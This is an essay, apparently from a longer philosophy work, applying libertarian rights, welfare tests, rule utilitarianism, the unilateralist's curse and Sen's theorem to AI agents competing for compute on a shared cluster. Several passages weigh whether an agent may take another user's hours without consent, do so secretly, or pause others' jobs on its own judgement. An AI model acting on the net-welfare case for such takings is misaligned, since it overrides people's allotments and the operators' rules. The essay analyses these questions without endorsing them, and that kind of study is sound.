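The most direct reply is to ignore effects below some minimum. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka are *left-libertarians*, who combine self-ownership with an egalitarian view of natural resources. They consider a person who, while putting out a dangerous fire, unintentionally sends a bit of stone a hundred yards, where it lightly flicks somebody's hand. Since most people would not call this a violation of rights, they suggest that self-ownership might allow exceptions where

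- the chance of an incursion is very small,
- the harm would be trivial,
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or
- the benefits to others are enormous.

They leave open which of these to combine. Sobel tests each in turn and finds none adequate.

An exception for small risks would permit a state lottery that gave each rich person a small chance of losing his assets, and another that gave everyone a small chance of losing an organ. It would allow a stranger to play Russian roulette with your head if the revolver had enough chambers. It would also apply no matter how many people were exposed. A one-in-a-billion chance of death is negligible for one person, but if a factory imposes it on a billion people, we should expect about one death. And the exception would apply whatever the reason for taking the risk, even if there were no benefit.

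Small harms add up, so an exception for trivial harm can allow a serious one. Suppose an agent on the network infringes a right only if it delays another agent's job by more than five milliseconds. Each agent delays Ben's job by one millisecond, so none of them infringes his rights, but if all 999 others send a request together, his job waits nearly a second. A limit on Ben's total delay would solve this, but whether Ana's agent may send a request would then depend on what the other 998 had already sent, which it may not know. An exception for trivial harm also leaves owners with no claim against someone who takes a penny or a pin.

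Sobel thinks the exception for unforeseeable harm confuses blame with infringement. If you can see that someone's action is about to injure you and he can't, you may still defend yourself, which suggests that your right is at stake. The exception would not cover pollution in any case, because we know that cars pollute. Nor would an exception for enormous benefits cover ordinary driving, because a drive to work does not avert a catastrophe.

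Otsuka, writing alone, instead gives people a stringent right that others not intentionally use their minds and bodies as a means. This permits the network delays, because no agent uses anyone else's delay to get its work done. Sobel objects that it permits far too much. A neighbour who blows up his house to build a new one, knowing that the blast will injure you, doesn't use you as a means, since his plan would go just as well if you were away. An agent that knocked everyone off the network to finish a backup wouldn't be using them as a means either.

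### Permission with compensation

Another solution is a liability rule, which lets others affect an owner's property without prior permission if they compensate her enough to leave her no worse off in her own judgment. Small effects then require small payments. Nozick accepted a version of this for cases such as pollution.

The reply is strongest in the case of the network. If each agent delays every other agent equally, and each principal values the delays equally, each owes 999 small payments and receives 999 of the same size, so nobody needs to pay anything.

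That result depends on everyone putting a similar price on delay. Sobel imagines a character modelled on Howard Hughes who is so afraid of contaminants that he demands an extravagant sum for breathing slightly polluted air, or refuses any sum. If compensation must satisfy him by his own standards, he can still stop the factories. We could instead base compensation on how much the pollution really harms him, but then someone else would be deciding what is good for him, which libertarians reject as paternalism. Other people cannot be compensated at all, such as those living downwind on an island that no one can reach.

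Compensation also doesn't protect everything the arguments for domains were supposed to protect. If Ana may take Ben's hours and pay him afterwards, Ben no longer decides how others may use them, and the taking is wrong on Ripstein's argument however much she pays. Nozick's second premise also implies that a person whose plans matter has a complaint when others keep interrupting them, even if she is compensated.

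### Sobel's value-sensitive view

Sobel thinks a defender of self-ownership would do better to let the strength of protection vary with the harm. Suppose an infringement that causes harm N is permissible only if it produces a benefit of at least 20N. (His later paper uses 25N, but the exact figure doesn't affect the argument.) You may then borrow a neighbour's tennis racket without asking to fight off an attacker, but not just to try it out. You may not take his kidney, even to save a life. Planes may fly, because the noise and risk to those below are tiny compared with the benefits.

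Suppose each delay in the network harms the person delayed by 0.001. One request then does a total of 0.999 in harm to the other 999 people, and it is permissible if it is worth at least 20 × 0.999 = 19.98. No one has to consent, there is no sharp threshold, and a request that affected twice as many people would have to be worth twice as much. This handles accumulated harm better than an exception for trivial harm.

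Sobel acknowledges that his proposal gives up what Nozick and his successors call *inviolability*, the idea that nobody may sacrifice a person merely to benefit others. A strict libertarian might allow an infringement to prevent a catastrophe, but on the value-sensitive view a benefit twenty times the harm is enough, even in ordinary cases. For example, a tax that sets a rich person back by 1 and benefits someone in serious need by 50 is permitted for the same reason that mild pollution is. Libertarians had hoped self-ownership would rule out such taxes without any comparison of gains and losses. Sobel offers the proposal as the best available repair but does not hold the view himself. He is more attracted to consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes.

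Another limitation is that the multiplier, however large, can't protect Ben's idle hours in case 1, because he loses nothing when Ana's agent uses them. Sobel has a possible answer, because he allows lost autonomy to count as well as lost welfare, and he must have something like this in mind when he says you may not borrow the racket just to try it. But the proposal doesn't specify how much Ben loses by losing his say, and the result depends on that amount. Ana gains 100, so with a multiplier of twenty, her agent may not take the hours if Ben's loss is more than 5, but may take them if it is 0.5.

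Bryan (2020), in *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership*, also defends a weaker form of self-ownership, meant to keep what is attractive in the idea without the implausible strictness. Thrasher (2025), in *A Body of One's Own*, gives reasons not to weaken it too far. Some philosophers think people may have to share whatever others need for a minimally good life. Thrasher argues that if these philosophers also reject even minimal self-ownership, they must allow others to commandeer people's bodies, and they lose the ordinary explanation of why rape is a wrongful taking.

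### Mack's elbow room

The philosopher Eric Mack wants to avoid both the paralysis and the loss of inviolability. He thinks defenders of compensation and of the value-sensitive view have drawn the neighbour's boundary in the wrong place. They accept that a puff of smoke crosses it, and then explain why the crossing is permissible.

Sobel quotes Mack's "moral elbow room postulate", which holds that the claims we ascribe to people must not systematically prevent them from exercising the liberties those claims are supposed to protect. Suppose your claim over your garden forbade the smoke from my barbecue, and mine forbade the smoke from yours. Our gardens would be perfectly protected, but we could do very little in them. Such claims would defeat their own purpose, so minor intrusions of this sort don't infringe anyone's rights. The rights that remain can be as strict as before.

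Mack derives the postulate from what he takes to be the point of rights, that each individual "be allowed to live his own life in his own chosen way". This gives him an explanation, which Sobel finds elegant, of why intention matters. A rule against deliberately taking pins leaves people free to live almost any life they might want, whereas a rule against every unintended speck of dust would leave them almost no freedom. The distinction depends on how much liberty each rule takes from the person who acts, so it holds even if the victim suffers no more from a deliberate intrusion than from an unintended one.

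An agent on the network can do nearly all its work without reading other agents' files, so a strict rule against reading them leaves it plenty of room. But any work it does adds a little delay, so a ban on all delay would stop it from working. Mack's postulate therefore keeps the rule against reading files but rules out the ban on delay.

He still has to say what kind of delay, and how much of it, counts as minor. If the rule judges each act separately, an agent could split one enormous transfer into ten thousand small requests, each of which is minor. Sobel makes the same point about a generator whose owner switches it off and on again every half-hour. He suggests a yearly allowance of unintended harm instead, perhaps with some protection for people who suffer too much of it. That seems sensible, but someone has to choose its size.

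### Measuring elbow room without measuring welfare

Mack's view would lose much of its appeal if we could choose the allowance only by asking which one produced the most welfare. The simplest alternative is to count the actions open to each person. But a count treats the freedom to grate the skin off your forearm (Sobel's example) as equal to the freedom to worship. If we weight options by how much each person cares about them, the results depend on who lives nearby, and somebody may care mostly about doing things that harm others. We could weight them instead by how valuable they really are, but the more we do this, the less we are measuring a person's ability to live as *she* chooses.

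Some choices don't require any weighting. Replacing a ban on all delay with any reasonable allowance is a Pareto improvement in freedom, because everybody on the network can then do something, whereas nobody could do anything under the ban.

Choosing between two reasonable allowances is harder. In Sobel's example, an asthmatic and an industrialist both want some relief from strict rights but disagree about how much pollution to allow. Suppose one person on the network makes video calls and another sends large backups. Each has 100 tasks, and how many each can complete depends on the rule.

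| Rule | Calls completed | Backups completed | Total | Worse-off user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay without consent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small allowance | 80 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Large allowance | 50 | 100 | 150 | 50 |

These numbers don't measure how happy or well-off anyone is. Both allowances are better for both users than the ban. If we want the largest total, we should choose the large allowance, but then the caller completes 30 fewer tasks so that the other user can complete 40 more. This is the kind of trade that Nozick objected to, except that it is in freedom instead of welfare. If we want the worse-off user to do as well as possible, we should choose the small allowance. Sobel mentions this alternative but suspects that it wouldn't suit Mack, because it is too close to John Rawls's method of choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing one's own place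 in society.

Mack could deny that the caller loses anything she was free to do. He says similarly that refusing to give someone a kidney she needs doesn't prevent her from living her own life in her own way. Most people would agree that she has no right to the kidney, but if that is because it belongs to someone else, Mack is already relying on a view about who owns what. He was supposed to work out the boundaries of people's rights from the purpose of those rights, but here he needs the boundaries to decide what serves that purpose. Sobel thinks Mack must either accept trades between one person's freedom and another's, and so give up inviolability, or supply an independent account of which freedoms matter.

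In *Self-Ownership and the Duty to Assist*, Spafford (2022) reaches a related result from the definition of self-ownership. He sets three requirements for the thesis, one of which is that it assign a determinate set of rights. He argues that a thesis meeting all three can give people only a right to include their bodies in various actions, not permission to do things with them. Similarly, Ben's ownership of his hours would leave open whether he may slow Ana's traffic while using them.

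One could also give every principal an equal share of the network's capacity. Network engineers can do this without knowing users' plans or comparing their tasks, and it would fit Hart's equal right to freedom. But equal bandwidth doesn't give users equal room to act. The user with large backups may need a lot of bandwidth and not mind waiting, while the caller needs little and can't wait at all. An engineer who divides bandwidth equally without controlling waiting times favours one of them over the other.

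So elbow room can show that a rule paralyses everyone without measuring welfare, and that is enough to reject a ban on all delay. It can't by itself select one workable rule from several, because that requires a judgement about whose activities should give way. Mack says courts and local custom can make that judgement. Sobel replies, correctly, that whoever makes it will reduce some people's freedom to increase that of others. His case against inviolability also relies on an imaginary world that we share with immobile creatures who live on sunlight and mainly care about trying out chess openings in their heads. Our dust bothers them slightly, and they gain nothing from being allowed to make dust themselves. That is a fair test of a fundamental moral principle, but it is less relevant to the rules of a cluster whose users all need to send traffic.

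### The compute cases and the latitude that remains

Mack's view and the strict view give the same answers in the compute cases, because Ana's agent takes Ben's hours intentionally and could do most of its work without them. The value-sensitive view can differ in case 1. The last row of the table adds the network, using the same costs as above.

| Case | Strict side constraint | Mack's elbow room | Value-sensitive view at 20 to 1 |
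|---|---|---|---|
| 1: uses idle hours | No | No | Yes, unless losing his say costs Ben more than 5 |
| 2: uses needed hours | No | No | No, because 20 × 30 = 600 and Ana gains 100 |
| 3: buys the last hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4: asks and pays 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4: takes without asking | No | No | No, as in case 2 |
| Request that briefly delays 999 others | Only with 999 consents | Yes, within the allowance | Yes, if worth at least 19.98 |

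Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avert a catastrophe. Ana's unfinished job is not a catastrophe, so such an exception would not help her.

On this account, an agent has less latitude when more of the shared system belongs to particular users. Ana's agent could take twelve of the cluster's twenty hours if the operator left them all unassigned, but it may use only ten once each user has an allotment. In return, Ana no longer has to worry that Ben's agent will use up the hours before hers can. None of the three arguments for guaranteed domains determines how many hours the operator should assign.

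It also depends on how easy consent is to get. Ben could leave a standing instruction that anyone may use his idle hours until he needs them back. Case 1 would then be permissible on the strictest view, and his domain would remain intact. In case 4, if Ben's agent can answer in a second and has the power to lend the hours, Ana's agent loses little by having to ask. If only Ben can agree and he is asleep, Ana's job won't finish tonight.

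## Net welfare gains as the ground of permission

If Ben is asleep and nobody else can lend his two hours, a rule of consent leaves Ana worse off by 100 and Ben better off by 30. On the net-welfare account, her agent may take the hours, because the gain exceeds the loss by 70. But "more good than harm" can mean at least three things, which give different answers once somebody loses. The answer can also depend on whether agents weigh each act or people weigh the rules that agents follow. Rules chosen for their results may look very much like guaranteed domains.

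### Three tests for a gain

An act passes the *Pareto test* if it is a Pareto improvement, as in case 1. Ben loses nothing in that case, so there is no loss to compare with Ana's gain.

An act passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the people who gain could make the result a Pareto improvement by compensating the people who lose, whether or not they do so. In case 2, Ana could give Ben 40 and both would be better off, so taking the hours passes even if she gives him nothing.

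An act passes the *largest-sum test* if no other available act would produce a higher total of gains minus losses. The result does not depend on whether anybody could pay compensation.

The table compares each act with leaving the hours alone, and assumes that Ana's agent has no better option.

| Case | Pareto | Kaldor-Hicks | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: uses idle hours | Pass | Pass | Pass |
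| 2: uses needed hours | Fail, Ben loses 30 | Pass | Pass |
| 3: buys the last hours | Fail, Ben loses 30 | Pass | Pass |
| 4: asks and pays 40 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4: takes without asking | Fail, Ben loses 30 | Pass | Pass |

The Pareto test is the strictest of the three. An agent that followed it would never buy anything that a rival wanted, but it would use Ben's idle hours without asking, so the test isn't a cautious version of the guaranteed-domain account. The test is more plausible as a sufficient condition, on which an act that helps someone and hurts nobody is permissible, and any other act needs further argument. But people who object to the nap in a stranger's bed reject even this, and economists have proved that it can conflict with rights.

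The other two tests agree throughout the table only because the table uses one unit for everything. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of welfare to Ana, the head of a large company, and 4 units to Ben, a student. Ana would pay up to 100 dollars for the two hours, and Ben would give them up for 30. She could compensate him and still be 70 dollars ahead, so taking the hours passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. But if she pays nothing, she gains 100 units and he loses 30 × 4 = 120, so total welfare falls by 20.

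If Ana were the student and Ben the company owner, and she would pay at most 20 dollars, she couldn't compensate him. The taking would then fail the Kaldor-Hicks test, although she would gain 20 × 4 = 80 units and he would lose only 30. An agent that measures gains and losses by what people would pay therefore tends to favour whoever has more money.

The largest-sum test can also be the more demanding one. If Ana's agent could take two hours from a third user, Carla, who would lose only 10, the net gain would be 90 instead of 70. Taking Ben's hours would then fail the test, even though it would still do more good than harm.

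Kaldor avoided sums of welfare because they required a disputed assumption. As *Welfare Economics* recounts, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 had benefited the community more than it had hurt the landlords only if one treated everyone affected as in some sense equal. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for that assumption. Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need it, because it was enough that the gainers could have more than compensated the landlords.

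A payment that nobody makes does not seem to justify anything to the person who loses. Vilfredo Pareto apparently agreed. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) point out that he argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if someone pays it, though some writers credit him with an early version of the Kaldor-Hicks test. Lozada (2024) shows that following Kaldor's version of the test can impoverish one of two parties, and following Hicks's version can impoverish the other.

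The test can also approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose a cluster's operator can buy two processors for Ana and one disk for Ben, or one processor for Ana and two disks for Ben. Each would rather have one of each device than two of the same. If the operator switches from the processor plan to the disk plan, Ben could give Ana his extra disk. She would be better off than before the switch and he would be no worse off, so the switch passes. But if the operator switches back, Ana could give Ben her extra processor, so that switch passes too.

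Economists call this a Scitovsky reversal, after the economist who described it in 1941. According to *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used the possibility of such reversals to question cost-benefit analysis in general. The largest-sum test can't produce a reversal, because two plans can't each have a higher total than the other. But it requires the comparison between people that Kaldor wanted to avoid.

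### Weighing each act

On a *direct* account, the agent applies a welfare test to each act. The best-known version is act utilitarianism, which uses the largest-sum test. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) gives the example of someone who pushes into a queue because she thinks her time is worth more than that of the person ahead. Queues would soon disappear if everyone reasoned this way.

Roff's queue-jumper is thinking mostly of herself, which isn't quite utilitarian, but a version of the problem remains even if she counts everyone's interests. Suppose agents on a cluster are allowed to move their jobs ahead of any job that is worth less. Each move may raise total welfare on its own, but users can no longer tell when their jobs will run, so they can't plan around them.

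A direct account gives an agent more freedom to use others' resources but less choice about its own. Ana's agent may take Ben's hours without asking, but if Ben's job were worth more than Ana's, it would have to give up her hours, whether or not anyone asked. In *Rights, Goals, and Fairness* (1978), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon compares moral theories by how much freedom they leave a person in meeting their requirements and how much protection they give her from others. He notes that critics have seen traditional utilitarianism as extreme in both respects, because it requires one specific act and sets no limit on what others may do to someone if the total welfare is large enough.

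Scanlon adds that freedom and protection impose burdens on others. Giving Ben a claim to his hours reduces Ana's control over her own options. So Ben has to show that control over one's hours matters enough, for anyone in his position, to outweigh the burden on others, and his wish to pursue his own projects undisturbed isn't enough to show that.

### Rules and rights chosen for their results

An *indirect* account applies the welfare test to rules or rights, which agents then follow instead of weighing each act. Mill held such a view about justice. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that someone has a right to a thing if society ought to defend her possession of it, and that he could give no reason for this other than general utility. He was thinking particularly of security, since a person can't rely on what she has for anything later if anyone stronger can take it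 at any moment. Mill still allowed exceptions, and thought it could even be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life.

In *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1976), R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking to explain how someone could be a utilitarian without constantly calculating. In everyday life, people are often hurried, ill-informed and tempted to favour themselves, so they need fairly simple principles they can learn and follow. At the other level, they use as much time and information as they can get to choose the principles that would do the most good. A person who has chosen principles this way can return a lost wallet without working out whether he needs the money more than its owner.

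Scanlon is drawn to a similar two-level view, but he also counts fairness, equality and people's ability to decide what happens to them as goods in themselves. He doesn't measure these goods by how strongly people want them, so a majority's feverish desire to impose its religion doesn't weaken the right of a minority that cares little about religion.

On his account, the belief that people have a certain right usually rests on three claims:

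1. Without the right, people or institutions would behave in a certain way.
2. The result would be unacceptable.
3. Giving people the right would lead to a different result.

An indirect case for guaranteed allotments on the cluster has the same form. Suppose there are twenty users, and every night some agent finds a taking that would produce a net gain of 70. If agents may carry out such takings, users will protect themselves by booking hours they don't need or running jobs before the data are ready. If each user loses 5 a night by doing this, the total loss is 20 × 5 = 100. Allowing the takings then leaves the users 30 worse off overall each night, even though each taking does more good than harm on its own. An operator who cares only about total welfare should therefore give users allotments that others may not take from. If each user lost only 2 a night, the total loss would be 40, and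 the same operator should allow the takings.

Some of the rights Scanlon discusses don't depend on this kind of calculation. During a drought, a village limits each household to one bucket of water a day. Dudley knows that some water will be left over and wants to use it on the flowers in the public garden. If the rule exists only to make the water last, there seems to be no objection. But Scanlon isn't fully satisfied with that answer, and suggests that perhaps Dudley should tell the others about the surplus so they can all decide what to do with it.

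He concludes that rules can serve two purposes. Some coordinate people towards a shared goal, and no longer serve their purpose when someone can reach the goal better by breaking them. Others divide control over matters on which people disagree, and Dudley would be taking more than his share of control even if he used the water very well. The same distinction applies to Case 1. If allotments exist only to prevent congestion, Ana's agent may use Ben's idle hours, but if they also exist to give each user control of part of the machine, Ben still has a complaint.

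### Rule worship and collapse

Critics argue that an indirect account is unstable. Suppose Ana's agent can take Ben's hours secretly. No one will find out or change her bookings, so taking them would produce a gain of 70 without the loss of 100. If the agent refuses, it seems to put the rule above the welfare the rule is supposed to promote, which critics call *rule worship*. If it takes the hours, it is following a rule with the exception "unless breaking this rule does more good". But that exception covers every case in which a direct account would permit the taking, so the indirect account *collapses* into case-by-case weighing. Roff thinks attempts to separate the standard for right acts from the method of choosing them often end this way.

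One reply is that agents may mistakenly use an exception when it doesn't apply. Suppose an agent judges on 100 occasions that a taking would do more good than harm. It is right 70 times, with an average gain of 20, and wrong 30 times, with an average loss of 60. The net result is 70 × 20 − 30 × 60 = −400, so a rule without the exception is better by 400, even though most of the takings would have been beneficial.

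That is a good reason for a rule, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An act utilitarian who knew her own record would also stop taking hours on such weak evidence. If she found ten occasions when the evidence was overwhelming, she would still take the hours, and she could ask why the rule should stop her.

The objection has less force for someone deciding how a large number of agents will behave. If a designer gives every agent the exception, users will soon notice that jobs sometimes lose their hours, so she has to consider the loss of 100 even if no single taking causes it. She may reasonably choose agents that never take an allotment, knowing that on some night one of them will pass up a real gain, and this doesn't make her a rule worshipper. But if the agent on that night knows everything she knows, its only welfare-based reason to obey is that she was right to build it that way.

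Scanlon, by contrast, distinguishes the value of having a right from the harm done by a particular breach. A policeman may want to search someone who, on this occasion, doesn't mind. The harm to that person doesn't measure how much it matters that people can refuse searches. When we decide whether people should have the right, we should compare the value of being able to refuse with the security benefits of letting police search more freely.

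Scanlon is right that these values can differ, but that alone doesn't explain why the value of having the right should decide a case in which little of it is at stake. His drought example explains this if one accepts that control is worth sharing out for its own sake, because each taking then does some of the damage that the right exists to prevent. But an act utilitarian could include this damage in her sum, and if losing his say is a loss of 5 to Ben, she would still take his hours for a gain of 70. To rule this out, Scanlon has to hold that Ben's right to decide settles the question, at least in ordinary cases. He does suggest that justification can end with assigning someone a right, so that others must accept what its holder chooses even when the result isn't the best.

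He doesn't think such rights are absolute, and says nobody should keep to the one-bucket limit while the pump-house is on fire. This suggests a way to allow exceptions without collapse. A rule can list the kinds of emergency that suspend it, such as a fire or a threat to life, which an agent can recognise without adding up everyone's gains and losses. On some nights, following the rule will still lead to a worse result than breaking it, and an indirect account has to accept that.

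### Losses for people who gain nothing

Nozick argued for side constraints from the separateness of persons, which is also the basis of a common objection to maximizing total welfare. Hart, in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), calls this objection the distinctively modern criticism of utilitarianism and quotes John Rawls's charge that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

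The usual reply is that people who lose on one occasion will gain on another. If Ana and Ben are equally likely to be the one who needs extra hours, each gains 100 half the time and loses 30 the other half. Each therefore gains an average of (100 − 30) ÷ 2 = 35 per occasion, so both would have reason to agree to the practice in advance. But this reply works only if the roles change. If Ben's jobs are always the less valuable ones, he loses 300 over ten takings and gains nothing.

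Another reply is to change the sum. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) describe the standard tool for this, a *social welfare function* that multiplies each person's welfare by a weight before adding. Equal weights give the utilitarian total, but they point out that choosing equal weights is also a judgement about how to distribute benefits. If Ben is badly off and his losses count four times as much as Ana's gains, the result in case 2 is 100 − 4 × 30 = −20, so her agent should leave his hours alone. Scanlon considers a stronger view, on which no number of less urgent interests can outweigh the most urgent ones.

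Weights can protect people who are badly off, but they don't give Ben a domain. With the weight of four, Ana's agent may take his hours once her gain exceeds 120. Compensation would answer him more directly if Ana actually paid it. If she doesn't, an advocate of net welfare has to say that Ben's loss is regrettable but justified, and the objection is that it isn't justified.

### Comparing and estimating welfare

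Robbins's doubt about comparing welfare applies to any sum of different people's welfare. Nobody can observe that Ana's satisfaction is three times as large as Ben's. *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) replies that his scepticism amounts to a kind of solipsism, and that comparisons between people are judgements, open to reasoning like other judgements. We seem to make them all the time. Someone who gives up her seat to a man on crutches has compared his discomfort with hers, and it would be odd to call that comparison meaningless.

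Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. In case 2, Ana gains 100 and Ben loses 30, so taking the hours produces a net gain unless we have undervalued his losses relative to her gains by a factor of more than about 3.3. If Ben's loss were 90, an error of just over 11 per cent would reverse the result. This favours letting agents act on large differences but not on small ones, provided they have decent information to begin with.

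Agents may not know how much each person would gain or lose. Rosenfeld and Xu stress that people know things a planner doesn't and act on what they know, so a planner may have to give them reasons to report truthfully. If agents allocate hours by asking what each job is worth, Ben's agent does better by reporting a value of 300 than 30, and Ana's agent can respond by reporting 1,000. Charging Ana what she bids discourages exaggeration, but it brings back the advantage the rich have when hours are sold.

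Ana's agent may also estimate gains and losses in Ana's favour. Its task is to finish her job, and it knows her deadline and plans but can see little of Ben's job except its place in the queue. Suppose a taking would gain Ana 40 and cost Ben 60, for a net loss of 20. If the agent overestimates her gain by half and underestimates his loss by half, it will expect a gain of 60 and a loss of 30, and go ahead.

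Requiring the estimated gain to be at least three times the estimated loss could correct for this, and would exactly cancel the bias in this example. In practice nobody knows the size of the bias, and it may differ between agents. An estimate from someone with no stake would be better, but getting one takes time, and that person would know even less about both jobs.

An indirect account can treat the bias as a reason not to let agents make such estimates at all. Scanlon thinks this kind of mistrust explains much of the support for rights where lives are at stake. A person might reasonably join a voluntary scheme that guaranteed her an organ if she needed one, in return for a small risk of having to sacrifice herself as a donor. Before joining, she could check the safeguards and find out who would make the decisions. That doesn't mean everyone should have the power to sacrifice her whenever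 they think it would save more lives.

Scanlon also considers letting people count the general benefits of someone's death but not the benefits to themselves, and doubts that they would reliably tell the two apart. The stakes on a cluster are far lower, but Ben could similarly join a pool that lends idle hours under published rules and still object to a general permission for anyone's agent to take them. Scanlon doesn't think mistrust is the only reason for rights, because people also have different ideas of what is good and care about who makes the choice.

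### The unilateralist's curse

Even impartial agents can take too much when there are many of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups whose members all care only about the common good and can each carry out an initiative alone. The initiative goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, whatever the others think.

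Suppose ten agents can each pause Ben's job to clean up the cluster's shared storage. The clean-up would help everyone a little, whichever agent did it, but Ben would lose more than the others gained. Each agent has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the clean-up as beneficial, and their errors are independent. The chance that any one agent correctly leaves Ben's job alone is 0.95, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one acts is

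1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

If each of N agents has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful clean-up for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With twenty agents and an error rate of 5 per cent, it is about 64 per cent. Beneficial clean-ups don't have a matching problem, because if a few agents are too cautious, another will probably do the job.

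Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits before him, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

If the agents are identical and have the same information, their errors coincide. Either all ten misjudge the clean-up or none does, so the chance that anyone acts is back to 5 per cent. If each agent could pause a different user's job, the average number of wrongful pauses would be 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 whether or not their errors coincided. With independent errors, a bad night would usually mean one or two users losing their hours. With identical agents, nothing would go wrong on 95 nights out of 100, but all ten users would lose their hours on the other five.

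Identical agents also can't check one another. If ten independent agents voted and acted only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a harmful clean-up would fall from 40 per cent to about three in a million. If their errors coincided, every vote would be unanimous and the chance would stay at 5 per cent. Agents that share a model but see different information would presumably fall in between, so a designer needs to know how closely their errors agree before relying on a vote.

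Agents can reduce the unilateralist's curse without communicating. Each can estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that all the others have judged it more harshly, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one of the models that Bostrom and colleagues examine, a lone agent should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four, where 1 is the typical size of an error. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore complains that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that affects agents as such. But to adjust this way, an agent needs some idea of how many others could act and how independent their errors are.

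Otherwise, agents can defer to a law, a vote or a single decision-maker, while keeping their own opinion of the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting. They also suggest that a rule consequentialist's best set of rules would probably include such a norm, which is another reason, on an indirect account, to limit what agents do on their own judgement.

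One objection to deference is that it would also have prevented some admirable acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. Whether the curse would have the same effect among AI agents depends on whether they are otherwise too timid or too bold.

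Requiring unanimous consent has the opposite fault. If all ten users must agree to a beneficial clean-up, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that somebody blocks it is again about 40 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse.

A guaranteed domain avoids both faults where only one person's things are at stake. If the clean-up needs only Ben's hours, only Ben has to decide, so adding agents doesn't make a mistake more likely. He is also a better decider than the tallest user, because he usually knows what his hours are worth to him. But he may care little about what the clean-up is worth to everyone else, and he has no reason of his own to agree unless they can offer him something for his hours.

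## Whether guaranteed domains and welfare gains can both be respected

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always leave each person's domain to that person and also avoid any outcome when everyone would prefer another. An agent that tried to satisfy both accounts this way could therefore not always succeed, even though the second requirement takes very little from the net-welfare account, since it never lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss.

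### Sen's theorem

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* sets three conditions on rules that use people's preferences to rank options for the group.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever preferences people have.
- *The Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each control the ranking of at least one pair of options. The rule ranks higher whichever of the two that person prefers, even if everyone else disagrees.

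The third condition is meant for private matters, such as whether your walls are pink or white. The ranking must also have at least one option that isn't below any other, so that there is something to choose.

This Pareto principle is weaker than the Pareto test because it applies only when everyone prefers the change. It doesn't cover case 1, where Ben gains nothing from the use of his idle hours.

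Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks nobody should read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to read it.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

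Suppose each of them controls whether he reads the book himself or nobody does. Then:

1. Prude prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Lewd prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Together these give Prude > Lewd > nobody > Prude. Whichever option we choose, another one ranks above it.

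Because the rule has to work for all preferences, one combination for which it fails is enough to refute it. The example covers every case in which the two protected pairs share one option. If both people control the same pair, their rights conflict when they disagree about it. For pairs with no option in common, suppose Ana controls the choice between *w* and *x*, and Ben the choice between *y* and *z*. Ana ranks the options *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and Ben ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Ana's right puts *w* above *x*, and Ben's puts *y* above *z*. Both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, so the ranking is *w* > *x* > *y* > *z* > *w*, which is another cycle.

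### Two agents and one processor

Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads, but the same conflict can arise between people who have no wish to meddle. Minding their own business would therefore not always prevent it, though Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend more on people learning to respect one another's choices than on the rule.

Suppose the cluster has one experimental processor, which can run one job tonight. Ana and Ben each decide whether their own agent uses it. Ben expects it to overheat and slow his other work, so he wants it to stay idle. If somebody has to use it, he would rather run a light job on it himself than have Ana run a heavy one. Ana wants to know whether the processor works. She would most like Ben to go to the trouble of testing it, but she would rather test it herself than leave it idle.

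| Who uses the processor | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's agent | +10 | −40 | −30 |
| Ben's agent | +30 | −10 | +20 |

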